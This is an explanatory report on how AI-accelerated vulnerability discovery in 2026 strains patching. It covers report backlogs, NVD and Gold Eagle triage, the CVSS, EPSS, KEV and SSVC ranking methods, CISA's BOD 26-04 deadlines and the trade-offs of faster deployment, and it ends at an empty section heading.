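In HackerOne's worked example, one search finds 800 flaws and a second, equally thorough search finds another 720. If each search catches the same fraction *p* of the flaws that remain, then p × N = 800 and p × (1 − p) × N = 720, where *N* is the original number of flaws. Dividing the second equation by the first gives 1 − p = 0.9, so *p* is 0.1 and *N* is 8,000. About 6,500 flaws would remain after the two searches. This estimate is too low if the first search found the easy ones. A better model that finds new kinds of flaws also raises *N*, which can make a well-searched program look worse.

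### From one flaw to many tickets

Once maintainers release a patch, every organisation that uses the software has a second round of work to do. Each program that contains the open-source component needs its own update. According to Help Net Security, a single flaw in ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing tool, can spread to 18 or more packages that include its code.

Suppose a company uses five of those packages, each on 200 machines, and four teams share the machines. Its scanner could record 1,000 vulnerable instances. If the company opens a ticket for each package and team, one flaw produces 20 tickets, and each ticket's owner has to test and schedule an update. Thousands of other companies do the same work for the same flaw.

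Most of these tickets did not exist yet in May, because ordinary scanners look for published flaws and about 95% of the reported flaws had no public advisory. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report and a repaired company system. In that time, databases and scanners have to add the flaw, and testing commonly takes two to six weeks. Tuskira added up the typical lengths of these stages to get its estimate, and it sells software to shorten them. Even if the estimate is off, maintainers who cleared their backlog would create many new tickets for their users.

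Microsoft's customers have already received such a wave. In July 2026 the company released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities at once, a record at the time, Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* reported. Microsoft attributed the growth to AI-aided discovery, according to Krebs on Security (2026). IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026), relaying a count by the news site BleepingComputer, lists higher counts for three later months, with 974 fixes in September, 1,411 in October and 1,235 in November, compared with 63 the previous November.

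Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 1,093 for the same November release. The difference of 142 matches the number of flaws in the Edge browser, which some counts leave out. By either count, Microsoft has issued more than 5,100 fixes this year.

One installation can apply many fixes. About half of November's flaws were in Windows, and Microsoft bundles Windows fixes into one monthly update per machine. An organisation that opens a ticket for each update, rather than each CVE identifier, avoids much of the paperwork. Its engineers still have to test an update that changes far more code than last year's, and they may have less time to test it.

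### HackerOne's growing backlog

A backlog can grow even when security teams fix flaws faster. In TechRadar's *AI floods security teams with findings*, HackerOne's chief executive writes that security teams on its platform cut the time to fix a critical vulnerability by roughly 50% over a year, while their backlog of unresolved critical vulnerabilities grew nearly 29-fold.

These data come from HackerOne, which sells help with the problem they describe. The article doesn't give the size of the original backlog or the number of customers, so the growth may have started from a small base. As a rough check, Little's law implies that a stable queue would need 58 times as many arrivals to produce a backlog 29 times as large with a stay half as long. HackerOne also says that researchers' earnings on the platform rose by just over 25% in a year, which makes a 58-fold rise in valid critical reports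 from them hard to believe. More likely, the queue is growing and the repair time covers only the tickets that teams have closed.

False reports make the problem worse before any repair begins. A language model can write a convincing account of a flaw in seconds, but an experienced analyst may need hours to show that the flaw does not exist. Suppose an analyst's 40-hour week is filled by ten genuine reports, which take two hours each, and 20 false ones, which take an hour each. If another 20 false reports arrive each week, the analyst falls a further 20 hours behind each time, although the software has no more flaws than before. Genuine reports are delayed too, because the analyst cannot tell them from false ones without reading them.

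Reports can also overstate the danger of a real flaw. Reviewers checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and confirmed 90.6% as real, but agreed with the rating for only 62.4%. More than a quarter of these findings were therefore real flaws given too high a priority.

Experts disagree about how much false reports still matter. HackerOne's chief executive regards validation as the bottleneck. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that this concern is "probably a bit outdated" because organisations have learned to use Mythos and similar models well. The two may be describing different sources of reports. Outside firms rejected only 6% of the Anthropic findings they had reviewed by November, but a public reporting channel also receives submissions from people who haven't checked their findings.

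### Shared services under strain

The overload has reached the US National Vulnerability Database, a list of disclosed flaws that many security teams rely on to sort their tickets. Analysts at NIST, which runs the database, used to aim to "enrich" every CVE record with details such as the affected products and a severity score. Since 15 April 2026, they have prioritized certain groups of records and left the rest unscheduled.

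The Hacker News (2026) lists three priority groups: flaws in CISA's KEV catalog, in software the federal government uses, and in critical software, such as programs that run with elevated privileges. All other flaws still appear in the database, but a company may have to work out for itself which of its products they affect. It can also email NIST to request an analysis.

NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Its staff enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024. Under its new rules, NIST moved the backlogged records published before March into the "Not Scheduled" category.

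NIST had sped up its processing, but flaws still arrived faster than it could handle them, so it reduced the number it would accept. A much larger influx followed. By November, software makers and researchers had obtained about 95,000 CVE identifiers for 2026, according to Chris Goettl of the patching company Ivanti, quoted by Krebs on Security. At its record 2025 pace, NIST would have processed fewer than half of them. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some flaws with a high potential impact, so each organisation has to do more of the ranking itself.

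The US government has also set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities discovered by AI. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs the Treasury to coordinate scanning, validate flaws and prioritise repairs, working voluntarily with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July and said it had begun taking reports. An official said one aim was to stop participants from wasting resources by "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities" (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

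According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), CISA says Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Those that meet the standards for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, an existing system. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE, and its analysts could become a new bottleneck. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the centre lacks the funding for enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait there for weeks or months.

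Participation also limits the clearinghouse. Moussouris says researchers around the world will continue to scan whatever they like and report directly to maintainers. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, warns that companies may hesitate to give the government details of unpatched flaws without legal protection. A central store of such flaws would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. Lorenc and Moussouris still see value in the clearinghouse, particularly if it tells affected organisations about a fix and what to do until they can install it.

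### Reducing the load

HackerOne's chief executive wants stricter evidence standards that require researchers to show how to reproduce a flaw and what harm it could do. If the overloaded analyst in the earlier example could reject each of the 40 false reports in ten minutes because it lacked this evidence, those reports would take under seven hours a week instead of 40. The rule would do little for Anthropic's backlog, because more than nine in ten of the reviewed findings were real and still needed a repair. Organisations can also read reports from proven researchers first, but newcomers with valid findings then wait longer.

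Removing duplicates also saves triage time. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) discloses that many of the findings the company had reported were duplicates of its other findings, so it lowered three of its totals in November. By then, maintainers had received the same flaw more than once from a single sender. Companies that scan the same popular code with similar models are also likely to report the same flaws. But even if half of the spring reports had been duplicates, maintainers would have received about 13 distinct flaws a day, more than eight times as many as they were patching.

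Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and the company now considers their existing workload when it contacts them. Slower reporting gives volunteers time to repair the worst flaws properly, but it also leaves them unaware of the flaws still waiting to be reported. In May, Anthropic and its reviewers had confirmed 827 flaws of high or critical severity that they had not yet reported. An unreported flaw is just as exploitable as a reported one that hasn't been fixed, and an attacker with a comparable model may find it independently. Slower reporting is therefore safest when few others can find the same flaws, but Anthropic expected comparable models to become widely available soon.

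The flyingpenguin blog post *Mythos Grading Mythos* raises a sharper objection, that Anthropic's explanations account for late patches but not for its failure to attach a proposed patch to each report. A good patch would spare the maintainer from designing one, but the maintainer would still have to understand, test and release it. A model that misdiagnosed the flaw may also repeat the mistake when it judges its own patch.

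Anthropic's experience with paying customers suggests that who owns the code matters at least as much as the supply of patches. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with a less capable model than Mythos Preview. That is about 100 a day, compared with 1.5 a day for the open-source reports. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a coordinated disclosure process. The comparison is loose, since the companies' flaws may have been easier to fix and far more people may have been working on them.

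## Which flaws should be patched first when there are only days to act?

A team with only days to act should start with flaws that attackers already exploit on systems reachable from the internet, especially if a program can carry out the whole attack and take full control of the system. In June 2026, the US government made a similar rule compulsory for its civilian agencies. Teams more commonly sort flaws by severity, which produces a very long list and often puts the wrong ones at the top.

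### Four ranking methods

Severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The person scoring a flaw records, among other things, whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attack depends on a user's mistake, and how far the attacker could read, alter or disable the system. A formula turns these answers into a score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. The score doesn't measure how likely anyone is to attempt the attack.

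The scale also has only 101 possible values, and many flaws share the same few. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ranked 38,368 flaws from 2025 by their scores 30 days after publication, then selected the top 5%, or 1,919 flaws. Only 241 scored above 9.8. The other 1,678 came from the 3,743 flaws tied at exactly 9.8, so the tie-breaking rule, oldest first, determined most of the list.

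The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model recalculates this probability daily from details such as the vendor, the flaw's age, online discussion and public exploit code. It doesn't account for the damage an attack would do or for a company's own defences. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, publishes both EPSS and CVSS.

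A low EPSS score can still mean a substantial risk over a longer period. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) extends the 30-day forecast to a year by assuming that the score stays constant. On that assumption, a 3.5% chance of exploitation in 30 days becomes about 35% in a year.

The KEV catalog lists flaws that attackers are confirmed to have exploited. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, credible evidence of attacks and an effective mitigation, according to SC Media's *You can now nominate vulnerabilities for CISA's KEV with this form* (2026). The catalog doesn't rank its entries, and it is incomplete. VulnCheck's rival list has 4,599 flaws, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), roughly three times as many as CISA's.

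Ryan Dewhurst runs KEVIntel, a company that confirms exploitation of flaws that CISA has not yet listed. In Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them all* (2026), he says that CISA's size can slow it down and that its catalog gives more weight to what federal agencies need. The evidence is also harder to check because many AI-written exploits do not work.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed by CISA and Carnegie Mellon University, gives a recommended action instead of a numerical score. In CISA's version, an analyst judges whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, whether they would gain partial or total control, and how much an attack would harm the organisation's mission or the public. A decision tree then maps the answers to one of four labels, from "Track" (no action needed yet) to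 "Act" (repair as soon as possible). Judging harm requires knowledge of the organisation, so a team with thousands of tickets struggles to do it for each one.

These methods often disagree. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth system on 600 Microsoft flaws and found very little agreement about which were most urgent. Some disagreement is expected because severity and likelihood differ, but a team that uses only one method may not realise how much its list depends on that choice.

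### Which scores find the flaws that attackers use?

EPSS does better than CVSS in most comparisons, although both miss many of the flaws that matter. In 2025 Empirical Security, which maintains the EPSS model, tested a rule of patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher. Its *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that the rule covered 74.6% of the flaws exploited in the following 30 days. The rule also selected just over half of all scored flaws, and attackers exploited only about 6% of those. EPSS achieved roughly the same coverage by selecting 6% of flaws, of which attackers exploited 47%. For the roughly 239,000 flaws in the test, that means patching about 14,000 instead of 121,000.

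That test probably makes prediction look easier than it is for new flaws, because it covers every published CVE, including old flaws that attackers use month after month. Martinuz and Ceravolo set a harder test. They removed flaws that CISA had already listed in its KEV catalog, then counted how many of each method's choices were added over the next 180 days. Of 40 such additions from 2025, EPSS found 16 and CVSS found five. Many flaws tied at a CVSS score of 9.8, but even the best possible choice among them would have raised the CVSS total only to nine. For flaws published in early 2026, CVSS found four of 11 and EPSS found three, though a different tie-breaking rule could reverse that order. Each method missed more than half of the listed flaws in both periods.

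Koscinski and colleagues are more critical of EPSS and conclude that it rarely predicts exploitation, because fewer than 20% of the KEV flaws they studied had an EPSS probability above 50% at any time before CISA listed them. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because 50% is a very high threshold. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe CVE-2025-68613, which had a probability of only 3.5% a week after publication but still ranked in the top 5%. By day 30 its probability was 63.8%, and CISA listed it in March 2026, 82 days after publication. A team that uses EPSS should therefore look at a flaw's rank as well as its probability.

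The same flaw dropped out of the top 5% by severity after the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 8.8, down from an initial CVSS score of 9.9 from another provider. Differences between providers' scores may become more important now that NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the body that assigned the CVE identifier has supplied one.

The first week matters most to a team with only days to act, and confirmation that a flaw has been exploited is often available by then. CISA had listed 70 of the 2025 flaws by the seventh day after publication, more than the 60 it added over the following 180 days. Of those 60, a team would have identified 23 using EPSS scores from the seventh day and 14 using CVSS scores.

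### The federal directive

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, bases deadlines on four factors and leaves out the CVSS score. A binding operational directive is compulsory for federal civilian agencies, but not for national security systems. CISA says it made the change because attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

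An agency has to establish whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step of the exploit, and whether a successful exploit gives partial or total control. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), lists all 16 combinations of answers, which lead to five different deadlines.

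| Deadline | Flaws it covers |
|---|---|
| 3 days, with a check for prior compromise | In KEV and giving total control, if also exposed, automatable or both |
| 3 days | In KEV, exposed and automatable, with partial control; or outside KEV but exposed, automatable and giving total control |
| 14 days | All other flaws in KEV; or outside KEV but exposed, and either automatable or giving total control |
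| 60 days | Outside KEV and exposed, with neither of the other two factors; or outside KEV, not exposed but automatable |
| Next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild | Outside KEV, not exposed and not automatable, even if giving total control |

Press accounts differ on what triggers the three-day deadline. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the trigger as at least three of the four factors, which matches the table. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* uses a flaw with all four as its example, which a reader could easily mistake for the minimum. The patching company Automox argues that the combination of factors matters rather than the count, but this is true only of the longer deadlines. A single factor can mean 14 days, 60 days or the next upgrade, while any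 three factors lead to the three-day deadline.

Satter (2026) reports in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that an agency can meet the deadline without a patch by disabling the product or taking it off the internet, and that the three days are calendar days. Disconnecting a machine can also lengthen the deadline, while a new KEV listing can shorten it. According to Automox, an agency must treat a machine as exposed unless it can show otherwise.

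The check for prior compromise, which CISA calls forensic triage, is necessary because a patch generally does not remove an attacker who is already inside. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the recommended schedule, which starts when CISA adds the flaw to KEV. An affected agency decides within two hours whether the case requires triage. During the first day, it saves evidence of a break-in that a restart would erase, such as the contents of memory, before installing the patch and beginning containment. It spends the second day looking for signs of an intruder and finishes a report by the end of the third.

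Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after the order, to start meeting these deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for providers to adopt matching rules.

The directive replaced two earlier ones. BOD 19-02, from 2019, covered internet-facing systems and set deadlines of 15 days for critical flaws and 30 days for high-severity ones. BOD 22-01, from 2021, established the KEV catalog, with standard deadlines that the security company Tenable describes as 14 days for recent flaws and six months for older ones, regardless of where the affected machine was. CISA sometimes set shorter deadlines, and Tod Beardsley, who used to run its KEV section, says the reasons were "always a little mysterious."

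The new rule requires every flaw in the KEV catalog to be fixed within 14 days, so only flaws outside the catalog can wait much longer. The deadline for old flaws that CISA adds to the catalog used to be six months. The change matters because most of the KEV flaws under near-daily attack are several years old.

CISA tested the rule on the flaws at only one agency, a large civilian one that it did not name. About 1% fell into the three-day tier, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, hopes the time saved on the 60% will go toward the urgent repairs. Press accounts don't give the total number of flaws. At the same proportions, an agency with 100,000 vulnerable instances would have 1,000 to fix within three days.

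Butera says CISA set a three-day deadline rather than a 24-hour one because agencies should be able to meet it. Beardsley doubts that more than a hundred agencies can. In Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, lawyers call the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warn that other organisations may mistake them for a universal standard. Dewhurst points out that just finding the affected machines and their owners can take a long time.

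Agencies may also have to judge some of the factors themselves. According to the directive, CISA publishes its answers on KEV status, automation and control for every CVE. But Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, reports that only 45.8% of CVEs are covered. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells the missing assessments. Old flaws may account for much of the gap, since CISA began publishing these answers in 2024.

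### Three flaws under two rules

Suppose a company has to rank three flaws. The first is in its VPN gateway and has a CVSS score of 7.5. It lets attackers read some of the gateway's memory, and criminals are already exploiting it with an automated tool. The second scores 9.8 and gives attackers full control of an internal payroll server. They could automate the exploit, but no one has reported an attack. The third is in a drawing program on office computers. It scores 7.8 because it gives attackers full control of the machine, but only after an employee opens a malicious file.

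| Flaw | CVSS score | Rank by severity | Factors under the directive | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN gateway | 7.5 | 3 | In KEV, exposed, automatable | 3 days |
| Payroll server | 9.8 | 1 | Automatable, total control | 60 days |
| Drawing program | 7.8 | 2 | Total control | Next upgrade |

The gateway is the only one of the three under attack. The company repairs it first under the directive but last under the severity rule. If the company took the gateway off the internet, the gateway's deadline would move to 14 days. If CISA added the payroll flaw to the KEV catalog, that flaw's deadline would drop from 60 days to three, and the company would have to look for an intruder.

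The example also shows a weakness in the directive. A test machine with the same flaw as the payroll server would have the same deadline, because CISA left out the SSVC question about harm to the organisation. CISA also deliberately treats internal systems as less urgent. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) explains that the agency believes attackers already inside a network mostly use valid passwords and poor configurations, which patches do not fix. In the intrusion Sysdig recorded, the attacker did rely on stolen credentials after the first machine. But waiting 60 days would be much riskier if agents could quickly find and exploit internal flaws.

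### A race between patch and exploit

A simple probability model gives a rough idea of how much a shorter deadline helps. Let *X* be the average time until attackers exploit a flaw and *R* the average time until an organisation repairs it. Assume that the two times are independent and follow exponential distributions, so the chance that the event happens tomorrow stays the same however long it has already taken. The probability that exploitation comes first is:

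∫₀^∞ (1/X) e^(−t/X) · e^(−t/R) dt = R / (X + R)

The first part of the integral is the probability density for exploitation at time *t*, and the second is the chance that the repair is still unfinished then. Suppose exploitation takes five days on average, in line with Mandiant's estimate for 2023.

| Average time to patch | Chance that exploitation comes first |
|---|---|
| 43 days | 43 / 48 = 90% |
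| 14 days | 14 / 19 = 74% |
| 3 days | 3 / 8 = 38% |

If repairs take three days on average and exploitation takes five, attackers will still exploit a flaw before it is repaired more than a third of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% would require an average repair time of about 13 hours. If exploitation took one day on average instead of five, attackers would beat a three-day repair 75% of the time.

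These numbers are illustrative. The 43 days in Verizon's data are a median, and an exponential distribution with that median has a mean of 62 days, which raises the first result from 90% to 93%. The calculation also treats the three-day deadline as an average repair time. If every repair finished exactly on day three, attackers would win 45% of the races, not 38%.

The exponential curve also fits the evidence poorly. With a mean of five days, 75% of flaws would be exploited within a week, but in Mandiant's 2023 data, only 29% of flaws first exploited after the patch were exploited that quickly. Attackers exploit zero-days before a patch is even available. The time to patch and the time to exploitation are also not independent in practice, because organisations patch faster once they hear of attacks, and attackers learn from the patch.

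Time to exploit also ends at the first known victim anywhere, so most organisations have longer before anyone attacks them. A mitigation can protect them while they test the patch.

The model applies only to flaws that attackers will eventually exploit. Google's analysts saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. If a team cut its average repair time from 43 days to three for flaws chosen at random, it would fix about one more flaw in every 830 before attackers exploited it. For flaws that attackers were certain to exploit, the same effort would fix about one more in every two in time. Choosing the right flaws to patch first therefore matters at least as much as patching quickly.

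### Waiting for proof

Confirmed exploitation is the surest sign that attackers will use a flaw, but defenders who wait for it let attackers move first. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, warned in July 2026 that the agency's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog needed updating for this reason. According to Axios, she wrote that defenders have less and less time to wait for confirmed exploitation of widely used internet-facing products. The security firm Dream has seen an attacker build a working exploit within nine hours of disclosure and aim it at government customers.

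DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported a deadline of 29 October. If these were the two PHP flaws patched on 21 October, agencies had eight days from the patch to the deadline, but any agency that waited for the final order lost most of that time and had only a few days left.

CISA officials reply that they need evidence before telling others to act. In MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay, who leads the agency's vulnerability management, says most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored" and urges agencies to focus on internet-facing systems and demonstrated exploitation. Beardsley thinks agencies did better with slightly longer deadlines, because very short ones can overwhelm IT teams and make them worse at setting priorities (Smith, 2026, *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Push Federal Agencies Toward Faster Vulnerability Patching*).

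Martinuz and Ceravolo's results give an idea of how much work it would take to act on predictions. The top 1% of flaws by EPSS, 384 in all, included eight of the 40 that CISA later listed. The top 5%, or 1,919 flaws, included 16, and the top 10%, or 3,837, included 20. Going from the top 5% to the top 10%, a team would have checked about 480 more flaws for each additional one it found. A single company would run only some of the affected software, so its list would be shorter, but the returns would probably fall in a similar way. That supports acting early on a small group of flaws rather than treating every prediction as an emergency.

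The directive already does this for flaws that are exposed, automatable and give total control, which must be fixed within three days even if nobody has reported an attack. Easterly's objection applies more to exposed flaws that meet only one of the other two conditions. Their deadline is 14 days, dropping to three once CISA lists them.

EPSS could help teams decide which of the 14-day flaws to fix first. Thorsten Rosendahl of Cisco Talos, a security research group, recommends considering it alongside CISA's factors. Dewhurst suggests gaining time with a virtual patch, usually a firewall rule that blocks the known attack while engineers prepare the fix. He considers virtual patches imperfect and temporary, but they let a team respond to a warning before the team has proof, without rushing an untested patch onto a live system.

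### Ranking with AI

Language models could answer the SSVC questions much faster than analysts, but the published test results are from old models. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT 4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini Flash 1.5 and DeepSeek R1 on 384 real flaws. It used 12 prompt styles and more than 165,000 queries, and compared the models' answers with CISA's own.

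Gemini did best. It had an F1 score of 0.79 out of 1 for judging whether attackers were exploiting a flaw. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that were correct with the share of true cases it found. Gemini was also the only model that chose the correct final action more than half the time. It gave about 22,200 correct recommendations and 11,900 that were too urgent. DeepSeek gave 26,600 that were too urgent, which was more than it got right. Prompts with worked examples generally helped.

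All four models tended to overstate the risk, and a team that can make only ten emergency repairs gains little from a list of 30 urgent flaws. Today's models are far more capable, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to what a team would get now. The study also lacked real answers to the question about harm to the organisation. Instead, Al Haddad and colleagues used an invented power plant, supermarket and leisure centre, each with an assumed level of risk.

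*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of this research, adds that many studies test models on flaws that became public before the models' training ended, so correct answers may come from memorized training data rather than analysis. The review recommends testing on later flaws, treating published accuracy as an upper bound, and using the models to support analysts for now. It also calls for a study of whether the models' explanations change analysts' decisions.

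EPSS is also a machine-learning system, and its makers score each version on how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 for the version released in June 2026, compared with 0.514 for its predecessor on the same data and about 0.025 for random guessing. Martinuz and Ceravolo tested the earlier version, so their results may understate how well the current one performs.

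CISA is also using AI to sort reports before they reach its analysts. Gazlay says Gold Eagle is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to pick out those that deserve attention. He also urges agencies to keep full inventories of their software and exposed systems, because without them neither analysts nor AI can identify which of the reported flaws affect an agency.

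## Can organisations patch faster without breaking their own systems?

Organisations can patch faster without much extra risk if they make most of the decisions before a flaw appears and try each patch on a few machines first. They can also block an attack within hours and take longer to fix the flaw. Language models now write patches for a few dollars each, but a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong, so an expert has to check it.

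### Why a finished patch waits

Part of the delay comes before a company hears of the patch. Agarwal's *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery* describes two cases that CISA coordinated in 2026. Maintainers needed no more than a day to start adding fixes to their source code, but the advisory came out seven weeks later in one case and 11 weeks later in the other. One of the projects never issued a numbered release at all. Attackers could read the public fixes for weeks before most companies' scanners could flag the flaws.

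The company then has to find out what the patch will break. Help Net Security gives some typical causes. A fix to how a program uses memory can change its timing, and a stricter check on input can reject data that used to work. A patch can also force changes to dependencies, the other components that a program needs to run. For example, if a patched library requires a newer version of a programming language that the payroll program does not support, the company has to wait for the payroll program's manufacturer to add support before installing the library.

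This validation takes two to six weeks of the 90 to 150 days that Tuskira estimated between a private report and a repaired system, although embedded, cryptographic or regulated components take longer. If the shortest validation goes with the shortest total and the longest with the longest, validation takes up 16% to 28% of the time, and a company that skipped it would still wait 76 to 108 days.

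Change approval and maintenance windows add the delays described earlier, and some systems can rarely stop. A hospital can't restart a patient monitor whenever a patch arrives, and a factory controller may run for months between planned stops.

Survey results are more encouraging. Enterprise Security Tech reports that 59% of organisations deploy patches within six days, up from 15% in 2023. eSecurity Planet's *Cloud Security Alliance Report Highlights Growing Patch Gap Risks* reports that 9% of organisations can fix critical flaws within 24 hours and 74% need one to seven days. But Qualys' records show 60% to 70% of vulnerable instances still open after a week. Respondents may have been thinking of their best cases, or counted a patch as deployed before it reached every machine.

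### Deciding earlier

The change committee can approve some emergency changes in advance. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) recommends a pre-approved process for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so that staff can restrict public access or isolate a system while engineers validate the permanent fix. The committee decides beforehand which changes qualify, which systems they cover and who may make them. During an emergency, an on-call engineer only has to judge whether the case fits.

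In the earlier VPN gateway example, skipping the weekly committee and the monthly window would save about 18 of the 22 days of waiting. The remaining days are spent waiting for the weekly triage meeting. To save those too, the company needs a trigger that doesn't require a meeting, such as a new entry in the KEV catalog. Staff also need to know what each change will affect. In ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout lists accurate inventories and a view of dependencies alongside "pre-agreed decision paths".

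A staged rollout shortens testing. Engineers install the patch on a small group of machines, and software monitors them for crashes, errors and slow responses. If the group stays healthy, the software installs the patch on a larger one. Otherwise, it restores the previous version. Engineers set the thresholds in advance, so nobody has to decide at each stage whether to continue.

The first group to receive a patch has to be large enough to reveal a fault. If a patch breaks one machine in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure among *n* machines is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10% for 100 machines and 63% for 1,000. Automatic rollback brings the vulnerability back. It also cannot reach a machine that no longer starts, and it may not undo a change to stored data.

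If engineers can patch a system without restarting it, they don't have to negotiate an outage with the business owner. Linux, for instance, can load corrected code into memory and redirect calls from the flawed function to the new one while the system keeps running. This works only for some patches, and engineers still have to test them. A company with spare machines can also avoid an outage by restarting its machines one at a time while the others carry the traffic, provided the handover between them works.

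A mitigation-first approach separates the decision to block an attack from the decision to change the software. The business owner agrees beforehand which functions the company could do without for a few days, and the patch then goes through the normal process. The number of systems that need emergency action can be small. In an example from Tuskira, a critical flaw in the web server program nginx seems to affect 1,200 instances. Only some of these include the flawed module, have the feature switched on and use the vulnerable configuration. Of those, only three can be reached from the internet without logging in and have no web application firewall. The company treats those three as an emergency and records its reasons for leaving the rest until later.

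### What haste can cost

The best-known faulty security update came from CrowdStrike on 19 July 2024. It was a file of detection rules for the company's Windows software, not a patch. The rules referred to a 21st input value where the program supplied only 20, so the program read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million machines. Many could no longer start normally, and somebody had to delete the file from each by hand.

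CrowdStrike's checking software had passed the file because of a separate bug. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of the program as a precaution, but they still received the rules because that setting did not cover rule files. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts for its rules. If it had stopped after sending the file to the first 1% of the machines that crashed, it would have disabled 85,000 machines.

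Cloudflare, which protects and routes traffic for many websites, had a similar failure in November 2025. According to The Week's *Blackouts*, an important file unexpectedly doubled in size and spread across the network, bringing down services including ChatGPT and a transit authority's app.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, covers outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The government and the companies say they have no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. Some outside experts doubt that so many failures in a week were a coincidence, but have not identified a cause.

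The NSA outage is the only one that an official has linked to flaws found by AI. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that after October's PHP alert, patching had left some systems unable to "come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026) reports that he also described systems failing to hand over to one another as expected. But Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* reports that he attributed the outage to "routine upgrades" at a congressional hearing. The NSA called it scheduled maintenance. These accounts can all be true, since an agency may install an urgent patch during routine maintenance. But the outage came 27 days after the PHP patches, so it is weak evidence that patching within three days would be dangerous.

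Slow deployment can still miss faults. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun deploying over the summer, and the failure appeared during a later server upgrade. A staged rollout with a few hours of monitoring for each group would probably have missed the defect.

In the Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'* (2026), Senator Mark Warner is concerned about the pressure to patch flaws immediately, "often all at once". The risk of breaking something grows with the number of patches. If each patch independently has a 1% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% for ten patches and 63% for 100. Engineers then also have to work out which patch caused it.

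The right patching speed differs between systems because it depends on whether a faulty patch or a break-in during testing is the larger risk. In an invented example, five days of testing would catch a fault with a 2% chance of causing a $2 million outage, so the testing is worth $40,000 on average. For an exposed gateway with a 1% daily chance of a $5 million break-in, five days of delay cost about $250,000 on average, so the company should patch at once. For an internal server with a 0.01% daily chance of the same break-in, the delay costs $2,500, so the company should test first.

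### Can AI write the patches?

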